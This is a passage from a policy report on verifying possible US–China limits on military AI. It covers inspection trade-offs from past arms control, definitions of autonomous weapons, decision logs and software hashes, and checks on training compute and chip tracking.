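The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because the other side catches it or because the finished weapon reveals the cheating. The right side is what it can expect to gain. With illustrative values of 0.8 for d, 0.2 for p, 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, the chance of detection must be at least 59%. If the weapon takes longer to build, so that p is only 0.1, the required chance falls to 19%. Battleships were easier to limit than aircraft partly because they took longer to build.

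Suppose that satellites alone give a 40% chance of detection in the first case, so inspectors have to supply the rest. Suppose too that once access is good enough for a 70% chance, the inspecting side would know so much that it would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Any arrangement between 59% and 70% would then work. If the base held more secrets and the safe maximum fell to 50%, no arrangement would. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation. (This assumes that inspectors rarely accuse an honest state.)

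The argument has been tested on three periods, including the years after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed inspectors in those years even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The most disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that hid the weapons programmes and organised his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime. American officials mostly read the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

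Between the world wars, governments could monitor battleships through spies and newspapers, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused. Its First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have made Britain's promise to defend France less believable.

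Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War negotiations with later ones that succeeded. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded once satellites had improved. In the first INF talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The second round produced a narrower system of monitors at factory gates. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but would not weaken Soviet defences.

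The Iraqi and British records are persuasive because they show officials weighing the danger in private. The Cold War comparisons are less clear-cut because relations between the two governments improved at the same time as the satellites and inspection plans. Coe and Vaynman point out that arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but not how many failed agreements the trade-off explains.

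Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it matters whether they can enforce one, and doubts that they are now. Vaynman has since given politics more weight. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), her new book argues that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise before the INF Treaty would fit both that account and the earlier one.

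### When civilian and military uses look alike

Almost every technology that governments have tried to limit has some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements fail. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, distinguish two features of dual-use technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely the technology is used in the economy and the armed forces, which determines how much unrelated information they will see. Agreement is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors then need deep access to sites that hold unrelated secrets.

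Vaynman and Volpe tested this on a data set covering many technologies over time. The table sorts a few well-known cases by the two features, but the sorting is rough and does not come from their data.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Where it is found | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Easy | A few large shipyards | Limits without inspections |
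| Aircraft, 1920s and 1930s | Hard; factories could switch from airliners to bombers | Airlines, factories and air forces | No limits among the great powers |
| Combat aircraft, 1990 | Mostly easy | Air bases | Limits with inspections |
| Uranium enrichment | Hard; the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material | Few plants | Declarations and inspections |
| Toxic chemicals | Often hard | Much of the chemical industry | Ban with inspections |
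| Germs and toxins | Hard | Hospitals, universities, companies and military laboratories | Ban without inspections |

By 1990 fighters no longer resembled airliners, which helped make it possible for the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe to limit combat aircraft along with tanks and artillery. Its members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 heavy weapons under inspection. The end of the Cold War also helped.

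The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, even though chemical plants are widespread and many of their products have both civilian and military uses. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. They may have managed this partly because an arsenal of shells and storage tanks is easier to recognise than a plant that could fill them. Hidden stocks remain a weakness. Syria kept some of its chemical weapons after claiming to have declared them all, and no member has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another.

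AI is probably one of the harder cases, because shops, laboratories and armies use the same chips and models. But drones, data centres and intrusion software are not equally widespread, so the finding does not rule out every limit on AI.

### What nuclear verification teaches about AI

Baker, whose work OpenAI's policy research team supported, is cautiously optimistic. He compared the systems for checking compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement: those to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, those to limit American and Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system of each kind has had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems did fail, and governments later improved some of them.

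His main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material. Its first safeguards, in the early 1960s, covered only research reactors. By the 1970s they could cover every nuclear facility a country declared. Negotiators did not design the safeguards to find secret facilities, partly because they thought far-reaching access was politically impossible. Iraq then came close to making a bomb, using buildings next to sites that inspectors were visiting. After this came to light in 1991, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors go to almost any suspicious location. It was ready in 1997, more than three decades after the first safeguards. The Soviet Union and the United States also expanded their checks in steps, from satellites in 1972 to inspections of medium-range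 missiles in 1987 and of long-range missiles in 1991.

Baker draws two recommendations from this history for rules on large-scale AI training. He says researchers should develop ways to check chips without revealing their owners' data and software, and governments should start with a limited system that they can expand quickly when the political will appears. With both in place, he argues, the foreseeable problems of secrecy, cost and legal authority would be no worse than those that governments managed in nuclear arms control. He estimates that inspecting data centres need not cost more than the IAEA's nuclear safeguards, which had a budget of about $150 million in 2022.

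The evidence behind this optimism is limited. Few governments are known to have tried serious cheating under the strongest verification systems, and a secret programme that succeeded would not be in the record. Apart from Iran's undeclared activities, which the IAEA detected but could not fully explain, the Additional Protocol has hardly been tested against a hidden weapons effort. Checks under the protocol can also be slow. In its report for 2021, the IAEA said it was still assessing 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

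Baker also lists differences that make AI agreements harder to verify than nuclear ones. Uranium emits radiation, and enriching it leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth. A training run leaves no such physical trace, and nuclear inspectors have never had to work out what a computer calculated. AI is easier to verify in one respect, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while uranium and its processing plants are more widely spread.

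The slow growth of nuclear inspection is a particular problem for Washington and Beijing. American and Soviet officials met regularly about verification for 15 years before they agreed on inspections. China has never let American inspectors count its nuclear weapons, although it has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants hundreds of times. AI developers may also change their methods several times before governments trust a way of checking them.

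### Questions to ask of a proposed AI limit

- What does the limit count? Inspectors need something they can recognise, such as a silo or a warhead under a cover. If they count a stand-in, as under SALT II, could a government change what matters without changing the count?
- Where can the other side see it? A satellite may be enough, or inspectors may have to enter a declared site. Somebody must also look for undeclared sites, a task that past treaties left largely to intelligence services.
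- How soon would cheating show? The IAEA checks the most sensitive nuclear material about once a month, because a country could turn it into a bomb quickly. A training run of 100 days could start and finish between yearly visits, and a software update could remove human control from a weapon in minutes.
- What else would inspectors learn? If a check exposes a weapon's weaknesses or a company's code, can its designers find an equivalent of the soft cover, which let New START inspectors count warheads without seeing them?

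## Can limits on autonomous weapons be defined and checked?

The United States and China define the weapons they would limit differently. The Pentagon's rule covers many weapons but bans none of them outright, while China has proposed banning a class so narrow that it may not include any weapon a military would want. Even if they agreed on a definition, an outside observer could rarely tell whether a person or a program had chosen a target. Records and tests could provide some evidence, but mostly after an attack and only if the attacker agreed to share it.

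### The American rule

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own once activated, even when an operator supervises it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, track and rank candidates. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with what academics call "human in the loop", and the supervised autonomous category with "human on the loop".

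Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specifically the operator chooses the target. A drone sent against a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, is still semi-autonomous. The same drone would be autonomous if it were sent to attack any tank of a certain model, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

Both kinds of weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but a person does not have to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. A flexible standard is reasonable within one army, which can decide what is appropriate for each weapon, but in an agreement between rivals each side would be judging its own conduct.

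The directive mainly sets out a review procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended and, if it cannot, will break off the engagement or ask the operator for input. Some supervised defensive weapons do not need this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities.

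### What is now in force

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has pushed the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. In a January 2026 memo, the department promised an "'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The memo did not replace Directive 3000.09, but on 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and requires him to review it every year. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. A weapon that chose its own targets while an operator watched could meet that requirement.

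The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, although the department could have revised it without publishing the changes. It has disclosed little about which weapons it puts through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The lawmaker, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited human judgment.

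Congress may make the standard harder to change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The bill would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the draft does not explain what appropriate judgment would look like.

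Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Led by a four-star officer, it would spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The command does not exist yet, but Hegseth wants a path to it by October 2027, and its commander would need Senate confirmation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its planned budget powers may need new legislation. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the preparatory team had issued a timetable. The term "autonomous warfare" covers more than autonomous weapons here, since the Army's related list of systems to speed up includes supply boats as well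 as autonomous artillery and other "fires".

The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance closely. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, KJZZ reports. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But without such monitoring, the Pentagon would have no monitoring records to show Beijing.

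### China's "unacceptable" weapons

China set out its definition most fully in a July 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal and operates without human control for its entire task. Nobody can stop it once it starts, and it kills regardless of conditions or target. It also learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

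On a natural reading, the ban covers only weapons that have all five features. A loitering munition that picks its own targets would still be allowed if its operator could call it off. An army has little reason to build a weapon that it cannot stop and that might attack its own troops, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The ban would therefore restrict China very little.

Most of the difficult questions about the proposal concern its "acceptable" class of weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. China does not specify whether a person must choose or approve the targets. In April 2018 its delegation said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. China does not appear to have published a domestic rule comparable to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders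 know less about how its armed forces approve such weapons than about the American process.

Some arguments favour starting narrowly. Chinese diplomats have argued that states need to agree first on what they are regulating, and a broad definition could cover missile defences that many navies already use. A narrow ban that the major powers joined might also achieve more than a strict one they rejected. In 2023, the United States proposed its own narrow ban in draft articles that it and six allies submitted to the UN talks. The articles would prohibit autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully, such as ones designed to attack civilians, so they would mostly restate existing law.

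Both positions require that a weapon can be stopped. The American directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions, and China considers a weapon acceptable only if it can be suspended. The governments could probably agree that every autonomous weapon must let a person call off an attack. But an enemy can disable that control by jamming the radio link, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

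### Geneva and A Coruña

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its review conference met in Geneva in the week of the Shenzhen summit and ended early on 21 November 2026. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

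About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and seven, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on them. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. China's position at the conference is less clear, since Khaama Press does not place it on either side.

The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross considered the decision a missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

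A consensus rule lets one government delay all the others. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026), a Greek news report, Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, and some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate outside the consensus process. Governments negotiated strong treaties that way on landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. The United States, China and Russia have joined neither, so a separate treaty on autonomous weapons might not bind the countries that matter most here.

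Washington and Beijing had also declined to sign a weaker text in February 2026, at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in A Coruña, Spain. Thirty-five of the 85 countries attending signed the text, whose 20 non-binding principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged testing and clear chains of command. Both countries had endorsed the first summit's statement, in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States had endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. They may have refused in A Coruña because they disliked other principles or the forum itself, so the refusal does not prove that either rejects human control. But it suggests that Bessent's announcement in November had little basis in a shared multilateral position.

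### Three tests of the Shenzhen wording

In remarks quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent described the understanding as covering either "any military decisions" that AI makes or only the launch of a "major military operation". The table shows how both wordings, the American directive and a natural reading of China's proposal would apply to three common uses of AI.

| Use | "Any military decisions" | "Major military operation" | Directive 3000.09 | China's proposed ban |
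|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commander approves a list of AI-selected targets | Met, at least formally | Met | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Allowed |
| One order releases a swarm that picks its own targets | Met only if the order counts for every later choice | Met | Usually autonomous; senior review | Allowed if someone can stop it |
| A ship's missile defence fires automatically | Met only if switching it on counts | Probably does not apply | Autonomous; exempt from senior review if supervised | Allowed |

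In the first case, software might propose 120 targets and a commander might approve them all in 20 minutes, or ten seconds each. A signed order would prove only that a person was involved. A better record would show which images the commander opened, how long each decision took and how many targets the commander rejected. Even that record would be ambiguous, because a commander who rejects nothing may have excellent software or may not be checking it. Instructors could help to distinguish the two in an exercise by planting 12 false targets in the list. If the commander caught only two, the approvals would be weak evidence of careful checking.

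American allies have not settled on one standard either. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, there are three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law.

In the second case, an officer might send 100 drones into an area ten kilometres square to destroy air-defence vehicles for two hours. Because the officer launched the operation, it would meet the rule on major operations. But software would choose each vehicle, so under the broader wording somebody would have to decide whether the officer's order covered those choices. If the officer had instead ordered an attack on one specific column of vehicles, the American directive might treat the swarm as semi-autonomous.

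The launch order would be easy to produce but would not show what the drones did next. Investigators would need each drone's record of what it detected, what instructions it received and when it committed to an attack. An enemy under attack might notice that the drones kept finding targets while it jammed their radio links. That would suggest autonomy, but the drones could also have been following coordinates a person entered beforehand.

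The broader wording cannot mean that a person approves every shot, because missile defence leaves too little time. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers ten kilometres in about 14 seconds, and several may arrive together. The American directive therefore exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects rather than people. Neither the American nor the Chinese navy is likely to accept limits without at least this exemption.

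Automatic defences still make mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The human crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. For a ship's defences, the useful evidence would be a log showing who switched on the automatic mode, when they did so, and which areas and types of target the crew had allowed. Another navy could not see any of this from outside the ship.

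### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the incident CCTV News recounted, the ship that American forces nearly boarded after an analyst relied on a chatbot was Chinese. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the ship was in the Middle East at the time. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

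The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* retells CNN's account in more detail. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst using it missed the error and used AI again to format the report. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely and cancelled the operation. Townhall's *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (2026), from a conservative American site, credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with finding the mistake in a review of the underlying work.

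People were involved at every stage. An analyst wrote the report, commanders believed it, and boarding teams prepared to act on it. If the mistaken boarding had gone ahead, it would have satisfied either version of Bessent's rule, which requires only that a person take part. The operation stopped because someone went back to the original data.

If CNN's account is right, it is good evidence that human review can work, but one case cannot show how often it does. The sources told CNN that similar errors had happened before and that the services had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying targets. A rule to address this would require an analyst to label conclusions that came from AI, and a second person to check the original data before anyone used force. The record of that check could later prove compliance. But it would also show Beijing how American intelligence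 tracks Chinese ships, so Washington would be reluctant to hand it over.

### Software that changes after inspection

Inspectors who examined a drone and its code could verify only the version they were shown. An army can build a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, so that changing a setting removes the need for an operator's approval without changing the hardware.

Good safety practice makes limits on autonomous weapons harder to check. Before such a weapon enters service, a Pentagon directive requires officials to confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a newer Pentagon policy that directs units to run automated systems that deliver software updates continuously. If a drone's software changed every two weeks, a yearly inspection would cover only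 one of 26 versions. The directive calls for new tests after changes, but the department would carry them out itself.

Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the software they examined. This is a short number computed from the code, and almost any change to the code produces a different one. On a later visit, they could compare hashes to check that a drone still ran the approved version, without reading the code again. But a dishonest owner could design the drone to report the approved hash while running other software. Every legitimate update would also change the hash, so inspectors would have to examine the new version.

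Even on a first visit, inspectors might not be able to tell from the code whether a weapon complies with the limits. The part that recognises targets typically consists of millions of numbers set by training, and engineers cannot reliably predict from those numbers what the weapon will attack, so they have to test it.

### Four partial checks

The simplest proposal is to limit hardware the other side can see. A treaty could cap large uncrewed warships or combat aircraft, which satellites can count at ports and airfields. Satellite images would not show which craft could attack without human approval, so the cap would have to include remotely operated ones. Both militaries would probably object to giving up craft that meet the human-control rule. This method would work poorly for small drones, because factories make them in huge numbers (Ukraine alone made well over a million in 2024) and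 soldiers can store them in ordinary sheds.

Decision logs deal more directly with human control. Each weapon or command post would record what the software recommended, what the operator saw, and who approved an attack. To make later changes detectable, each entry could include the hash of the entry before it, and each government could send the other a single hash of its log every day. The hash would not reveal targets or tactics. After a disputed attack, the government could disclose the relevant entries and show that nobody had altered them since it sent the hash. This method would not detect a weapon that kept no log, or an officer who recorded an approval without giving one. It would also depend on a government agreeing to disclose entries that might embarrass it.

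Shared test standards would require less trust. The two sides could agree on how to test whether a weapon stays within its area, stops on command and does not attack forbidden targets, then each run the tests privately. For example, if a weapon passed 300 independent trials without attacking a forbidden target, its error rate under those conditions would very probably be below 1%. Such a standard would give both sides the same definition of "reliable", but it would not show whether a government had reported its results honestly, or how the weapon would behave against an enemy who used decoys that were not in the tests.

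Governments could also notify each other before large exercises with autonomous weapons, and after accidents with them. A warning that a drone swarm near the Taiwan Strait was part of an exercise might prevent a dangerous misreading. The other side could check whether the exercise took place where and when the notice said, but not whether the drones were choosing their own targets. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. American officials could use those reports to decide what to tell Beijing, although the bill would not oblige them to share anything. China has no comparable public reporting requirement.

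## Can limits on training compute be agreed and checked?

Washington and Beijing have not agreed to any limit on training compute. The American rule on remote access restricts only one side, whereas a reciprocal cap would set the same maximum for both. Inspectors could probably check a high cap on very large training runs, because the data centres involved are hard to hide. A low cap would require them to find small sites and work out what declared chips are computing, and most of the tools for that are unfinished.

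### The limit on Chinese companies

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day.

The rule addresses a gap dating from October 2023. From then on, exporters could not send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the text did not say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there rented capacity to Chinese companies.

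Under the new terms, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP) to certain companies (National Law Review, 2026). These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers customers that train models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

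Data centre operators must also get American permission before switching chips they already own to this kind of use. Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Operators must also find out who owns their customers and show suppliers the records. According to Katten, if an operator refuses, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

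The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees an elevated risk that chips will be diverted to other users. It exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if the shipper files a monthly report listing the parties, destination, product, quantity and TPP. These reports form a partial register of chips abroad, but only the US government can read them.

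The legal basis is open to dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over such rentals, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. The bureau now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

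Because Washington controls the rule alone, it can use it as a bargaining tool, but China has no reason to help enforce it.

### What the threshold allows

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, can perform 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. The rule's threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to 757.6 H100s, so a data centre could rent up to 757 of them to Chinese companies without triggering the rule.

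The threshold limits computing speed but not total computation, so what a company can train depends on how long it runs its chips. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, about 40% of its maximum, 758 chips would together reach about 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second and complete 10^24 FLOP in 38 days. The real figure per chip varies with the model, the number format and the skill of the engineers. The same chips would need 52 years to perform the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP that the research group Epoch AI has estimated xAI used to train Grok 4, released in 2025.

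At a single site, the rule allows training of useful models but not runs anywhere near the size of the largest. It counts data centres together if they are linked, meaning that they share resources and balance work as a single whole. A company that rented 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites would stay below the threshold at every site. It is unclear whether the sites would count as linked if the company then joined the chips itself for one training run.

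### A proposal to bind both countries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has published a detailed draft of a reciprocal cap on training compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades, because they think such AI could cause human extinction. The agreement would apply to armed forces along with everybody else, though it isn't aimed specifically at military AI.

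It would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training above 10^23 FLOP on an existing model. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from on-site inspectors from both countries. Smaller runs would face no oversight.

This is a strict cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit, and Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 500 times the limit. Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a hard limit on training, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The thousandfold spread reflects how little anybody knows about the scale at which models become dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue for a low limit because of this uncertainty.

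The draft also restricts chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each country would hand over a register of these clusters with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The 16-chip threshold is based on the training limits. Assuming, optimistically, that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

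A council with the United States and China as its first members would run the agreement, and either country could veto its decisions. Chip sales between members would normally be approved and sales to outsiders refused. The United States would therefore have to replace its chip controls on China with controls on countries outside the agreement, though it could still block sales of chipmaking machines. That would be a large gain for China. The United States would also give up its lead in AI, as the draft acknowledges.

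The most unusual part of the agreement would ban or control research on more efficient training methods, training across scattered sites and better AI chips, because progress in any of these would weaken the cap. Officials from both countries would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI's team says such restrictions are normally a bad idea but considers them necessary here. They think monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. However, far more people know enough to contribute something, and a government could misuse any lists it kept of them.

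Scher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Neither government currently wants such an agreement. Inspections could leak secrets and might miss a hidden state project. Because existing chips would survive, a country that withdrew could quickly restart large-scale training. The draft also allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, such as data centres that belong to armed forces or intelligence agencies. That may be the only way to get generals to accept the agreement, but those sites matter most for limiting military AI.

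### Counting chips from factory to data centre

Much of the work on checking a cap builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, that developers keep enough records to prove how they produced it, and that governments track chips from the factory so nobody can secretly stockpile them. Later proposals have added many tools but mostly kept this design.

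Counting new chips is the easiest part, because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it reached a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this sufficient for now, with a halt in production as the last resort at any factory inspectors cannot monitor.

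Their judgement covers only technical feasibility. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims, so even the status of the inspectors would be sensitive. MIRI's draft cites a precedent in which Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Tracking new chips would not account for those already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records, customs data and electricity bills would narrow these estimates. Some governments are starting to collect such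 data for their own reasons. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

### Finding undeclared sites

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and releases nearly all of it as heat. It needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusually large for a building of about 2,000 square metres. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

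Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s if the owner does not try to hide them. They base this on a single test, in which a computer program searching satellite images for data centres found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a determined state might also hide its chips better, for example by placing them inside an aluminium smelter, where heavy power use would attract no attention. The review does not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although it considers the largest of these difficult to conceal.

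The table combines these findings with the earlier assumption of 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second for each chip.

| H100s at the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 2,500 years | Probably not without an informant |
| 758 | 38 days | 52 years | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | Usually, unless the owner hides it |
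| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | Very likely, even if the owner tries to hide it |

How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap. With a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a secret site with 10,000 chips would need four years to break the limit, and the builders, technicians and suppliers who came and went in that time could expose it. With MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same site could break the limit in about three days. Negotiators who want reliable checks therefore have a reason to prefer a high cap, even though it restrains training less.

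### Checking what declared chips compute

The best-developed way to check what the chips at a declared site have calculated is to repeat part of the work. The developer hands over its code, its data and snapshots of the model taken at regular intervals. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from one snapshot to the next and compare the results with the developer's. If a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 5% of them, rerunning 60 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one and would use 0.6% of the original compute.

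A cheat could design code and data to pass such spot checks. A rerun also shows only that the declared work was genuine, and the developer might have done other work on the same chips. Inspectors would have to add up all the declared work and compare it with what the site could have done. On the same assumption as before, 10,000 H100s could perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the owner declared 8 × 10^24, inspectors would ask about the rest. The owner might say the chips were idle, and power readings could help to check that.

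This accounting is much too coarse for a low cap. If inspectors could estimate the site's output only to within 10%, the error for one month would be about 10^24 FLOP, which is MIRI's entire limit. The same error would be 1% of a 10^26 FLOP cap.

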